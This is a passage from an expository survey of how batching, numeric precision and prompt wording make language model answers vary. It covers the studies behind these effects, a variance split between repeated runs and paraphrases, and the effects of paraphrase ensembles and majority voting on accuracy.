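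Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the top two tokens must be for batching to change which one ranks first. They ran a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the same text alone and in a batch of 32. The most likely token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), always where the gap between the top two raw scores was below 0.05, a split of about 51 to 49 or closer. Only 4.3% of positions were that close. Running the text alone a second time produced no flips. This test used float16, another 16-bit format. In bfloat16 the rounding steps are eight times as large, and a fine-tuned version of the model flipped at gaps of up to 0.5, or roughly 62 to 38.

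Flips are rare at any one token, but a long answer is likely to contain at least one. On school mathematics problems, the fine-tuned model had 197 flips in about 30,000 tokens. If flips are independent, an answer of average length (119 tokens) should differ between the two conditions about 54% of the time. In the test, 53.8% of answers differed. At the same flip rate, an answer of 1,000 tokens would almost always differ.

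This is a bigger problem for reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before answering. Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models, on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. They always selected the most likely token. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 combinations, in percentage points, for bfloat16 and for a 32-bit format that keeps about seven significant digits.

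| Model | AIME 2024, bfloat16 | AIME 2024, 32-bit | MATH500, bfloat16 | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The 9.2 points on AIME 2024 amount to fewer than three problems, because the competition has only 30. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by about a point, even though more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere in the text. Evidently, different chains of reasoning usually reached the same final answer, or the gains and losses cancelled out. Answer length varied a great deal, with a standard deviation across set-ups of about 9,200 tokens for a typical AIME problem, which matters to anyone who pays by the token.

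The studies disagree about the effect of batch size. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference between batches of 2 and 64. They used different models, chips and software, and the way software splits a sum can change from one version to the next. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that batching did not affect their bfloat16 model when the text was exactly 512 tokens long, but two of the three batch sizes did affect it at 384 tokens, so someone who tested only the longer text would have concluded that the system was deterministic.

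### Repeatable answers can still depend on the wording

Operators can remove this numerical noise, but doing so takes extra time, memory or both. In a test by Thinking Machines, a batch of 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual software and 42 seconds with the fixed order of addition, before much optimisation. Using the 32-bit format throughout doubles both memory use and running time, according to Yuan and colleagues. Their compromise stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which uses 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version and left at most 3.4% of answers diverging.

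Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained the model to widen the gap between its top two candidates. The share of answers that diverged fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy fell from 35.9% to 33.1%, and the benefit disappeared on a different kind of task. The remaining flips happened at about the same gaps as before. Training made near-ties rarer but didn't shrink the hardware's rounding errors, so it can't guarantee identical answers.

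None of this makes a model robust to rewording. On a deterministic server, the jacket question would always get the reply that starts with "Unfortunately", and the version without the comma would always get "Yes". Answers still changed in Faghih and colleagues' paraphrase tests, which used deterministic decoding.

An answer can also be repeatable even when the decision was close. If the decoder always picks the most likely token, reruns look the same whether that token had a probability of 51% or 99%. Token probabilities would show the difference, where the provider supplies them. Fu and colleagues suggest that a single run with its probabilities may be enough to estimate how sensitive an answer is to numerical noise, but they haven't yet tested this.

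### Two accounts of sensitivity to wording

Rounding errors are tiny, but rewording a prompt changes the input itself and can shift the scores much further. This doesn't explain why models don't learn to treat equivalent prompts alike, a question two recent papers investigate by examining models' internals.

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* starts from the hidden state, the long list of numbers that a model computes at each of its layers to represent the text so far. Let $\mathbf{h}_0$ and $\mathbf{h}_1$ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and let $\pi$ be the probability of a particular next token, such as the correct option. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by a straight line. Applied here, it gives

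$$\log \pi(\mathbf{h}_1) - \log \pi(\mathbf{h}_0) \approx \nabla \log \pi(\mathbf{h}_0)^{\top}(\mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_0)$$

where $\nabla \log \pi$, the gradient, measures how strongly the log probability responds to a small change in each number of the hidden state. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side can't be larger in size than the product of two lengths:

$$|\Delta \log \pi| \le \|\nabla \log \pi(\mathbf{h}_0)\| \cdot \|\mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_0\|$$

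A rewording can therefore change an answer's probability only slightly if the model represents the two prompts almost identically, or if the output hardly responds to the difference. For example, if the gradient has length 0.02 and the two representations are 5 apart, the log probability can change by at most 0.1. A probability of 0.51 would then stay between about 0.46 and 0.56, so a near-tie could still flip.

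The paper then measures both factors in models of up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gradient shrank in later layers, but the distance between equivalent prompts grew from nearly 0 to about 70, and their product rose. An image classifier tested for comparison instead gradually moved pictures of the same class closer together for much of its depth. In the language models, the template around a question generally affected the raw scores more than the question itself did, perhaps because the template determines what kind of token should come next.

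To test whether the distance causes the sensitivity, the researchers forced the two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer, and the sensitivity fell. This supports the account, but some reduction was expected because making the states equal left less room for later layers to differ. The bound is weaker evidence, because a high upper limit doesn't show that a large change occurs, and the straight-line approximation is reliable only over short distances. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because the classifier's distances were scaled to remove the effect of vector length, while the language model's distance of 70 is possible only without that scaling. Part of the growth in the language model may therefore reflect larger numbers in its later layers.

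Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look at combinations of words instead. An interaction is the part of a model's score that appears only when a particular group of words is present together. The researchers measure it by masking words. If $v$ is the log odds that the model gives to the correct answer, the interaction between two words is

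$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first only}) - v(\text{second only}) + v(\text{neither})$$

Larger groups follow the same pattern, and all the interactions together add up exactly to the model's score. In one test question, the model had to pick which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template made it switch from the right option to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. But the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", which a reader must combine to answer the question, fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

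Qin and colleagues applied this to 50 open models with five templates that differed in details such as capitals and separators. When a change of template altered the answer, about half of the important interactions reversed sign, and fewer than 7% stayed roughly the same. Most of the important interactions were unstable even when the answer did not change. Their sensitivity score measures the average relative change in these interactions, on a scale from 0 to 2. Even the most stable model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.27, and the least stable, Mistral-7B-v0.3, scored 1.75.

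Four factors went with lower sensitivity:

- Instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good replies, lowered it in almost every model.
- Larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones from the same series.
- Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. A different template may send the same question through different parts.
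- Worked examples in the prompt helped, and in most models the first example helped most.

All four mainly stabilized interactions between a few words. Interactions among many words were the least stable to begin with and improved little. The results also held for paraphrases and open-ended questions.

The sensitivity score falls as models' answers become more consistent across templates, but a large internal change doesn't affect the user on a question where the answer stays the same. The comparison of architectures also uses finished models that differ in training data as well as design, although the gap remained when Qin and colleagues compared models with similar numbers of active parameters.

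Neither account lets us predict which rewording will change a given answer. Both fit the near-tie mechanism, because they describe how harmless-looking changes to a template can move the scores. Whether that movement changes the answer depends on how close the leading candidates were.

### How much formatting and wording can matter

The best-known early figure is a gap of 76 percentage points, which Sclar and colleagues (2024) found by varying only the format of the prompts, as cited in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It was the largest gap found on a set of language tasks, so we can infer little from it about a typical prompt, and it comes from an older generation of models.

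Su and colleagues made an even smaller change. Test prompts often include several worked examples before the real question, and the researchers changed only the separator between examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and other symbols. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. Any of the three models could rank first, depending on the separator.

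GPT-4o had the widest gap, at 45.6 points, scoring 78.6% with "@" as the separator and 33.0% with "?". However, its average over all the separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark was an extreme case. Its 33% score isn't far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The model may have misread where the examples ended or replied in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise.

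Naming the separator in the prompt raised the MMLU score of Qwen2.5 7B by 14.2 points. If the prompt doesn't name the separator, a new line or an exclamation mark is a good choice. In a separate lookup task, good separators led the model to give more weight to the parts of the examples it needed.

Su and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B scored higher overall than the 8B version but was just as sensitive. On a test of common sense, the gap between its best and worst results was 40 points, compared with 29 for the 8B version. This seems to contradict Qin and colleagues, who found that larger models were steadier, but the two studies measured different things. Qin and colleagues averaged internal changes over many models and a few mild templates, while Su and colleagues compared two sizes of one model by their best and worst results out of 30. A larger model could be steadier on average and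 still fail badly with one particular symbol. Worked examples may both help and hurt, since they steady the model but add another formatting choice that can go wrong.

Ordinary rewording of exam questions can lower a newer model's score only slightly, as *Brittlebench* found for Claude Opus 4.5. This result is hard to compare directly with a separator experiment on older models, and it doesn't show how a model behaves when it has to plan, use tools and act.

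### Fifteen models as agents

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models came out between March 2024 and May 2026, and the newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The results don't cover later models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

The agents worked on two sets of tasks. One was GAIA, which has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The other was the 26 usable airline tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings for a simulated customer and succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state.

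The researchers ran each task five times in its original wording, setting the temperature to zero where they could and keeping the default settings for reasoning models. GPT-4o wrote the five paraphrases in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, missing words and small typos. In separate tests, the researchers made tools fail 20% of the time or changed details such as date formats and data field names.

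Outcome consistency was low across all the models, and an agent that could solve a task often failed when it tried again. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. The amount of computation also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Some of this variation came from outside the models, since the simulated customer can phrase things differently and web pages can change between runs.

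Sensitivity to paraphrases varied widely between models. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several had pronounced drops on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading can't change its behavior much. On the open web, the same misreading can lead the agent to run a different search, and every later step builds on it, much as a flipped token affects the tokens generated after it.

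Most agents coped well with failing tools and altered data formats, which seems odd given that they could have trouble with a casually worded request. The researchers caution that this part of the test may have been too easy, because their changes to the environment covered only some of the disruptions an agent would meet in practice.

Some of the rewordings may have been too easy as well. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A published rewording says the tower is in France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent can skip the first two steps. Rewordings like this would make an agent look more robust than it is.

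Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Another explanation is that small models fail more consistently, which also raises their consistency scores. The researchers give consistent failure as a likely reason some models became more consistent on harder GAIA questions.

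Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability, which also includes how well an agent predicts its own success, improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. The latest models handled paraphrases modestly better. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others, but their reliability also improved less than their accuracy.

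The study has several limitations, most of which its authors acknowledge. It uses only two benchmarks, a narrow sample of what agents do, and a single task in the airline set accounts for nearly 4% of the score. Each benchmark was run with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and another might produce different results. Choosing the metrics and combining them into an overall score also required judgement. Setting the temperature to zero may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be at the most accurate settings.

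### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Below 100% accuracy, agents that are equally accurate can still differ in consistency, as models A and B did in the earlier example. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its owner can identify them and route them to a person. One objection to measuring reliability is that a sufficiently capable model would succeed every time and so be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model with 100% accuracy but argue that current agents are far from that point.

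A separate consistency score adds less information as an agent's accuracy rises. If $\bar{p}$ is the agent's average success rate, its true outcome consistency can't be lower than $(2\bar{p}-1)^2$, the value it would have if the agent had the same success rate on every task. At an average of 60%, consistency can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1, so accuracy barely constrains it. The minimum rises to 0.36 at 80%, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%, where a separate score adds little.

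The minimum applies only to repeated runs of the prompts used to measure accuracy, not to reworded versions of them. An agent could solve 99% of the tasks in the benchmark's wording and still do much worse when customers word their requests differently, and only a test with other wordings would detect the drop.

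## Which variation resampling can average out

Rerunning a prompt samples only that prompt's answers, as the Scottish example showed. A short calculation gives the amount of variation that rerunning can remove by separating the variation among repeats from the variation among wordings.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Wording $j$ leads to the right answer with probability $p_j$, and $\bar p$ is the average of these probabilities over all the wordings that users might choose. A score of 0 or 1 with mean $\bar p$ has variance $\bar p-\bar p^2$. Subtracting and adding the average of $p_j^2$ splits this into two amounts:

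$$\bar p-\bar p^2=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p_j(1-p_j)]}_{\text{sampling variance}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p_j^2]-\bar p^2}_{\text{wording variance}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over wordings. The sampling variance is the variance among repeated runs of one prompt, averaged over wordings. The wording variance is the variance of the success rates across wordings, and it is zero if every wording works equally well.

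Now suppose a tester picks $m$ wordings at random and runs each one $s$ times. The share of right answers among all $ms$ runs has variance

$$\frac{\text{wording variance}}{m}+\frac{\text{sampling variance}}{ms}$$

With a single wording ($m = 1$), more runs shrink the sampling variance towards zero but don't reduce the wording variance. All the runs of an unlucky wording share the same low success rate, so averaging them doesn't cancel that error, though averaging over several wordings can partly cancel it.

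With a fixed budget of calls, $ms$ is constant, so only the wording variance depends on how the tester divides the calls. That variance is smallest when the tester runs each wording once. This ignores the work of writing the paraphrases and the risk that some of them change the question.

At temperature zero, every $p_j$ is 0 or 1, apart from numerical noise, so the sampling variance is zero and repeating the prompt doesn't help. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) uses temperature zero to isolate the effect of wording, and reports the share of a question's paraphrases that produce the most common answer.

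### Five wordings of one question

Suppose a question has two possible answers and five equally common wordings, which a model answers correctly with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The average is 0.6 and the total variance is 0.24, of which 0.128 comes from sampling and 0.112 from wording. Repeating one prompt can therefore remove just over half of the variance.

Sampling noise inflates the wording variance that a tester measures, just as it inflates the best-to-worst spread. With two runs per wording, the measured rates in this example would have an average variance of 0.112 + 0.128/2 = 0.176, which overstates the wording variance by more than half. The remedy is to subtract the noise:

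$$\widehat{\text{wording variance}}=S^2-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)}{s-1}$$

where $\hat p_j$ is the measured success rate of wording $j$ and $S^2$ is the sample variance of those rates. The formula needs at least two runs per wording.

As the number of samples grows, majority voting on a single wording converges on the right answer for the three wordings with success rates above 0.5 and on a wrong answer for the other two. Someone who picks one of the five wordings at random therefore gets the right answer 60% of the time, the same as with a single call. Votes spread evenly over all five wordings converge on the right answer because the average success rate is above 0.5.

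Spreading votes over several wordings can also make the result worse. Suppose the five wordings succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is 0.4, and votes spread over all five converge on the wrong answer, even though the first wording alone is right 90% of the time.

| Method | Wordings at 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 | Wordings at 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One call, random wording | 60% | 40% |
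| Five votes on one random wording | 62% | 31% |
| Five votes, one per wording | 76% | 28% |
| Unlimited votes on one random wording | 60% | 20% |
| Unlimited votes over all five | 100% | 0% |

The total variance is 0.24 in both cases, so a user can't decide from it whether to spread the votes across wordings. Spreading them brings the result closer to the average over wordings, which helps only if that average favours the right answer. With more than two options, the right answer has to be the most common one overall.

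### When one wording is much better than the rest

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, found a real case of this in robot control. They tested OpenVLA, which is built on a 7-billion-parameter language model. It takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Its developers had fine-tuned it on ten simulated tasks, each with one fixed instruction. Movements can't be counted like labels, so the researchers replaced the vote with a similar rule, under which the robot carried out the proposed movement closest to all the others.

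| Instructions used at each step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Original, most likely movement | 85.6% |
| Original, four random samples | 86.4% |
| Original plus three paraphrases | 68.8% |
| Three paraphrases without the original | 53.2% |
| One paraphrase, most likely movement | 47.6% |
| One paraphrase, four random samples | 58.0% |

Taking four samples of one paraphrase and combining them raised success by 10.4 points, so there was some sampling noise to remove. Success was still 27.6 points lower than with the original instruction. Adding paraphrases to the original instruction lowered success by 16.8 points, because the robot's chosen movement came from a paraphrase at 72% of the steps. Choosing the paraphrase in which the model was most confident gave a success rate of 57.6%, which was also lower than with the original instruction.

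One of the researchers reread 240 of the paraphrases and judged that 78 changed the task, but the penalty was similar on the rest. The bigger limitation is that OpenVLA had learned each task from a single sentence, whereas chat models learn from a huge variety of phrasings. A stronger robot model, OpenVLA-OFT, showed no clear gain or loss from combining instructions on the same kind of task. A developer who has spent weeks tuning one prompt may be closer to OpenVLA's situation, since an automatic paraphrase of that prompt will probably be worse than the original.

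Chat models can show a milder version of the same problem. On one of the tests by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 answered 94.0% of the questions correctly in their original wording and 89.7% when they were paraphrased. The other models lost between 3 and 6 points. But GPT-4.1's most common grade across the wordings differed from its grade on the original for only 3.1% of the questions, so a vote over the wordings would have lowered its accuracy by about 3 points at most.

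### How much of the variation comes from wording

How much each of the two sources contributes depends heavily on what the tester measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to suggest uses for a plastic bottle, running each of 10 prompts 100 times on every model. They counted the ideas and used an automatic scorer to rate their originality.

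| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 41% | 51% |
| Choice of prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated runs | 11% | 34% |

Someone who has already chosen a model can ignore the first row. Repeated runs account for about 18% of the remaining variance in originality and 69% of that in the number of ideas. Averaging over repeats would therefore make the number of ideas much more stable but do little to stabilize the originality score.

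These figures overstate the effect of small input variations on originality. Five of the prompts used deliberate strategies that would be expected to change originality, such as giving the model a creative persona or telling it to avoid generic ideas. Only four made minor changes, such as a paraphrase or added typos.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) instead compares whole answers to open-ended requests, using 42 models and 30 requests, each paraphrased several ways. It measures similarity with embeddings, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Repeated answers to one prompt had an average similarity of 0.821, against 0.781 for answers to different paraphrases. About four fifths of the dissimilarity between answers to different paraphrases therefore also appears when one prompt is repeated. However, answers can score as similar and still contradict each other, since "it is Edinburgh" and "it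 is Glasgow" are similar texts.

Gains and losses on different questions can cancel out in an average score, as they did in the paraphrase tests by Faghih and colleagues. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* measures how much of the effect of wording disappears in this way, using the interaction fraction:

$$1-\frac{\text{gap between the best and worst template's average scores}}{\text{average gap between the best and worst template on each question}}$$

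Suppose a test has two questions. If a model answers only the first correctly with template A and only the second correctly with template B, the fraction is 1, because its average score is the same with both templates. The fraction would be 0 if the model answered both correctly with template A and neither with template B.

Across 11 datasets and four fine-tuned models, an average of 54% of the gap seen on individual questions disappeared when the thesis compared only the templates' average scores. The figure was above 70% for judging whether a statement follows from a text and for judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It was only 15% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, because a few templates did badly on nearly every question.

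This is a ratio of gaps between extremes, so it doesn't mean that wording causes 54% of the variance. The models always took their most likely token, so there was almost no sampling noise to compare with the effect of wording. The models were also small (at most 8 billion parameters), and the ratio was lower in the larger model of each family (41% for Qwen3 8B against 66% for Qwen3 0.6B). The main score measured how much of the reference answer's text a model reproduced, so some of the gaps may reflect the form of an answer rather than its correctness.

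If the best template changes from question to question, searching for a single best one can't solve the problem. Spreading runs over several templates at least gives each question a chance of being run with one that suits it.

### Paraphrases or repeats on a fixed budget

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how best to divide a fixed number of model calls. They gave GPT-3.5 the first 1,000 questions from each of two factual datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with budgets of 6 and 12 answers per question. They measured how well disagreement among the answers identified the questions the model got wrong.

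The scores below are AUROC values, which the researchers use to test calibration. Each score is the chance that a randomly picked wrong answer comes with more disagreement than a randomly picked right one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Paraphrases × runs of each | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 6 | 79.0% | 66.8% |
| 2 × 3 | 82.9% | 68.2% |
| 3 × 2 | 84.3% | 68.9% |
| 6 × 1 | 84.9% | 69.6% |
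| 1 × 12 | 83.5% | 69.2% |
| 2 × 6 | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 3 × 4 | 86.4% | 70.8% |
| 4 × 3 | 87.4% | 71.1% |
| 6 × 2 | 86.4% | 72.0% |

Six paraphrases run once each did at least as well as twelve runs of a single paraphrase, with half as many calls. The differences between neighbouring rows are often within the noise, since most scores varied by about a point when the researchers repeated the experiment. Using paraphrases helped identify which answers to distrust and didn't lower accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show that a vote over paraphrases would be right more often.

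Cox and colleagues tested only old models, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the latter with and without chat training. Using six paraphrases instead of one raised the Llama 2 chat version's score by 4.4 points on TriviaQA and 5.0 on Natural Questions, but hardly changed the other version's scores. They conclude that chat training may make a model more dependent on wording.

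That seems to contradict Qin and colleagues, who found that instruction tuning made almost every model less sensitive to templates. Both findings could be right, because Cox and colleagues measured the share of variation that comes from wording. If chat training reduces sampling noise more than it reduces the wording effect, that share rises even though total variation falls.

Newer evidence is less favourable to paraphrases. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) compared three signals of correctness across 16 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash: agreement among repeats, agreement among paraphrases, and how much the answers changed when an irrelevant sentence came before the question. For example, a question about a singer's record might follow the remark that "an artist might release an EP during any year of their career". The table gives the same kind of score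 as before.

| Benchmark | Repeats | Paraphrases | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic stories) | 86.1% | 84.1% | 91.7% |
| FActScore (biographies) | 85.8% | 82.8% | 87.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 81.2% | 77.8% | 84.7% |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 79.2% | 77.3% | 82.3% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 64.3% | 63.4% | 72.2% |
| MMLU (high school statistics) | 57.7% | 54.7% | 59.7% |

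Paraphrases did slightly worse than repeats on all six tests. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the model that wrote the paraphrases, which may have changed the meaning of some questions. Adding a sentence leaves the question unchanged, but the method requires 60 answers per question, 30 with the added sentences and 30 without.

Differences in experimental design may explain part of the disagreement. Cox and colleagues repeated a randomly chosen paraphrase, so a bad paraphrase could harm either method. Wu and colleagues probably repeated the original question, in which case bad paraphrases harmed only the paraphrase method. Spreading calls over several wordings therefore looks worthwhile if somebody has checked the wordings, but may do harm otherwise.

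### Spreading attempts when tests can check them

A good checker makes it much safer to mix good and bad wordings, because a single right answer is enough. In the example with one good wording, the bad wordings would outvote it in a majority vote. With a checker, picking one wording at random and running it five times gives at least one right answer 83% of the time, while running each wording once does so 97% of the time.

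For any set of wordings, trying $k$ independently chosen wordings is at least as likely to succeed at least once as picking one wording at random and trying it $k$ times. If wording $j$ succeeds on a single try with probability $p_j$, and $\bar p$ is the average of $p_j$ over wordings, then all $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-\bar p)^k$ in the first case and $\mathbb{E}[(1-p_j)^k]$ in the second. The first is never larger because $(1-p)^k$ is convex in $p$. In practice, though, the user already has an original wording, and it may be better than the average paraphrase.

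In *Leveraging LLM Inconsistency to Boost Pass@k Performance*, Dalal, Segal and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on two reasoning models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They first checked whether reasoning at length before answering removes the effect of wording. For each model, they took a programming problem that it solved only some of the time and had the model write 30 variants. These could differ more than ordinary paraphrases do. For example, a story about tiling a royal causeway could become one about painting a spaceship. Experts removed variants that changed the task or its difficulty, about 6% of the coding variants they reviewed.

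Each model then attempted every variant 50 times. If all the variants were equally hard, the number of successes on each would follow a binomial distribution. At a true success rate of 60%, for example, the measured rates would have a standard deviation of about 7 points. The actual rates were spread more widely than the binomial distribution predicts, and the probability of a result at least that extreme by chance alone was about 3 in a million for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4 in 10,000 for o3-mini. This is strong evidence that the effect exists in reasoning models, but one coding problem per model can't establish how common it is.

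In another experiment, the average success rate on 25 variants of a coding problem was 60% without help, 68% with a one-sentence hint and 87% with a step-by-step guide. Success rates varied so much between variants that some without help had higher rates than others with a hint or even the full guide.

Dalal and colleagues then compared repeated attempts at the original problem with single attempts at different variants. The variants give higher coverage whenever their average success rate is above the success rate on the original. This should happen more often on hard problems, because a success rate near zero can rise much further than it can fall. On easy problems the variants should more often average lower, but several attempts will nearly always include a success anyway. For example, assume a rewrite shifts the success rate by up to 20 points in either direction, with every shift equally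 likely and no rate below zero. If the success rate on the original is 0%, the variants average 5%. Ten attempts at the original would all fail, while ten attempts at different variants would include a success 40% of the time.

The argument holds only if rewriting an unsolved problem can make it solvable. A model that lacks the necessary algorithm will presumably fail whatever story the problem is set in. The researchers therefore tested both methods on 60 competition problems, estimating success rates from 150 attempts at each original and 150 at its variants.

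| Model and method | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original | 29.8% | 40.4% | 44.1% | 47.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, variants | 26.5% | 40.3% | 44.6% | 48.0% |
| o3-mini, original | 57.1% | 70.4% | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| o3-mini, variants | 55.3% | 70.9% | 74.5% | 76.6% |

The variants did worse than the original wording with one attempt, but better with ten or more, by less than a point. Dalal and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised some of the public problems, which would favour the original wording. To remove this advantage, they replaced each original with the variant that had the median success rate. The benefit of spreading 20 attempts across variants then rose to 5.4 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.0 for o3-mini.

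Those larger gains are probably too high. Coverage calculated from measured success rates is biased downward, and the bias is large here because the researchers estimated the rate on each replacement from only 20 attempts. If the true rate is 5%, coverage after 20 attempts is 64%, but an estimate based on 20 attempts averages 48%. The estimates for the variants used far more attempts, so they were much less biased. The comparison on the public problems, which showed a gain of less than a point, is fairer in this respect, although memorisation may have reduced that gain.

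### Agreement among repeats as evidence

Users often treat a repeated answer as a confirmed one. If a user picks one of the wordings from the first example (0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1) at random and runs it five times, at least four answers will match 81% of the time. The matching answer will be right in 64% of those cases, only slightly more than the 60% for a single call.

If the user instead runs each of the five wordings once, at least four answers will match only 28% of the time, but when they do, the matching answer will be right in 89% of cases. With the second set of wordings, where four out of five lean towards the wrong answer, an answer shared by at least four would be right only 16% of the time.

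In the tests by Wu and colleagues, agreement among repeated answers separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well on arithmetic word problems (86%), but little better than guessing on high school statistics (58%). On SimpleQA, the rate of agreement differed from the models' accuracy by an average of 39 points, because the models often repeated the same wrong answer. The models also gave consistent wrong answers to some statistics questions even when the researchers varied the surrounding text.

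*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) found equally stable mistakes in a cancer research task. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 received a table of statistics about gene activity, and each ran every prompt ten times at temperature zero. One prompt asked for all the genes whose adjusted p-value, a measure of statistical evidence, was between 0.05 and 0.10. A spreadsheet filter would have found all 35. Each model generally returned the same wrong list on every run. The overlap with the correct list (genes on both lists divided by genes on either) was 0.47 for GPT-5.2, 0.28 for Gemini 3 and zero for Claude Opus 4.5.

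Two other prompts asked for the 20 most promising genes out of 127. Each model's answers were highly stable under either prompt, but the overlap between the two prompts' lists was 0.74 for GPT-5.2, 0.08 for Gemini 3 and 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5. Riasat describes the prompts as semantically equivalent, but one asked the models to weigh effect size together with statistical evidence, while the other asked them to rank by effect size and use the evidence only to break ties. A model that followed instructions could reasonably return different lists. The result shows that answers can be stable under each prompt and still differ between prompts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

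Claude Opus 4.5's perfect overlap doesn't prove that it is reliable either. In a separate ranking task, it returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table, and it kept returning such names when Riasat repeated the prompt. An eleventh run would probably have produced more of them, but checking the names against the table would have exposed the mistake immediately.

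## Voting when nothing can check the answers

An invented gene name is easy to catch when there is a table to check it against. Many tasks have no such table, so the user can only compare the samples with one another, usually by voting.

Suppose a model answers a word problem about selling eggs ten times. It gives the correct answer, 18, four times, and 26, 14, 9, 20, 36 and 3 once each. A program extracts the final number from each run, ignores the reasoning, and returns the most common answer, 18. The vote succeeds even though most runs were wrong, because calculation mistakes tend to lead to different numbers while all correct solutions lead to the same one.

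Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this technique in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, calling it self-consistency. They put examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt, took a vote over 40 answers per question, and compared the result with a single answer generated by always taking the most likely token. Voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but added only 1.7 points on a test of everyday knowledge. The smallest model, UL2 20B, went from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K, presumably because its right answers were seldom common enough to win the vote.

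Wang and colleagues also tried weighting answers by the probability the model assigned them. After an adjustment for length, this scored 74.1%, no better than a plain count, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its solutions.

### The vote settles on the modal answer

With enough samples, a vote returns the prompt's modal answer, whether or not it is right. By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the votes gets closer and closer to its probability. If the modal answer leads the runner-up by 5 percentage points, it is certain to win once every share is less than 2.5 points from its probability. The vote's accuracy on that task therefore tends to 100% if the modal answer is right and to 0% if it is wrong. Over $T$ tasks, it tends to

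$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[\text{the modal answer to task } t \text{ is right}]$$

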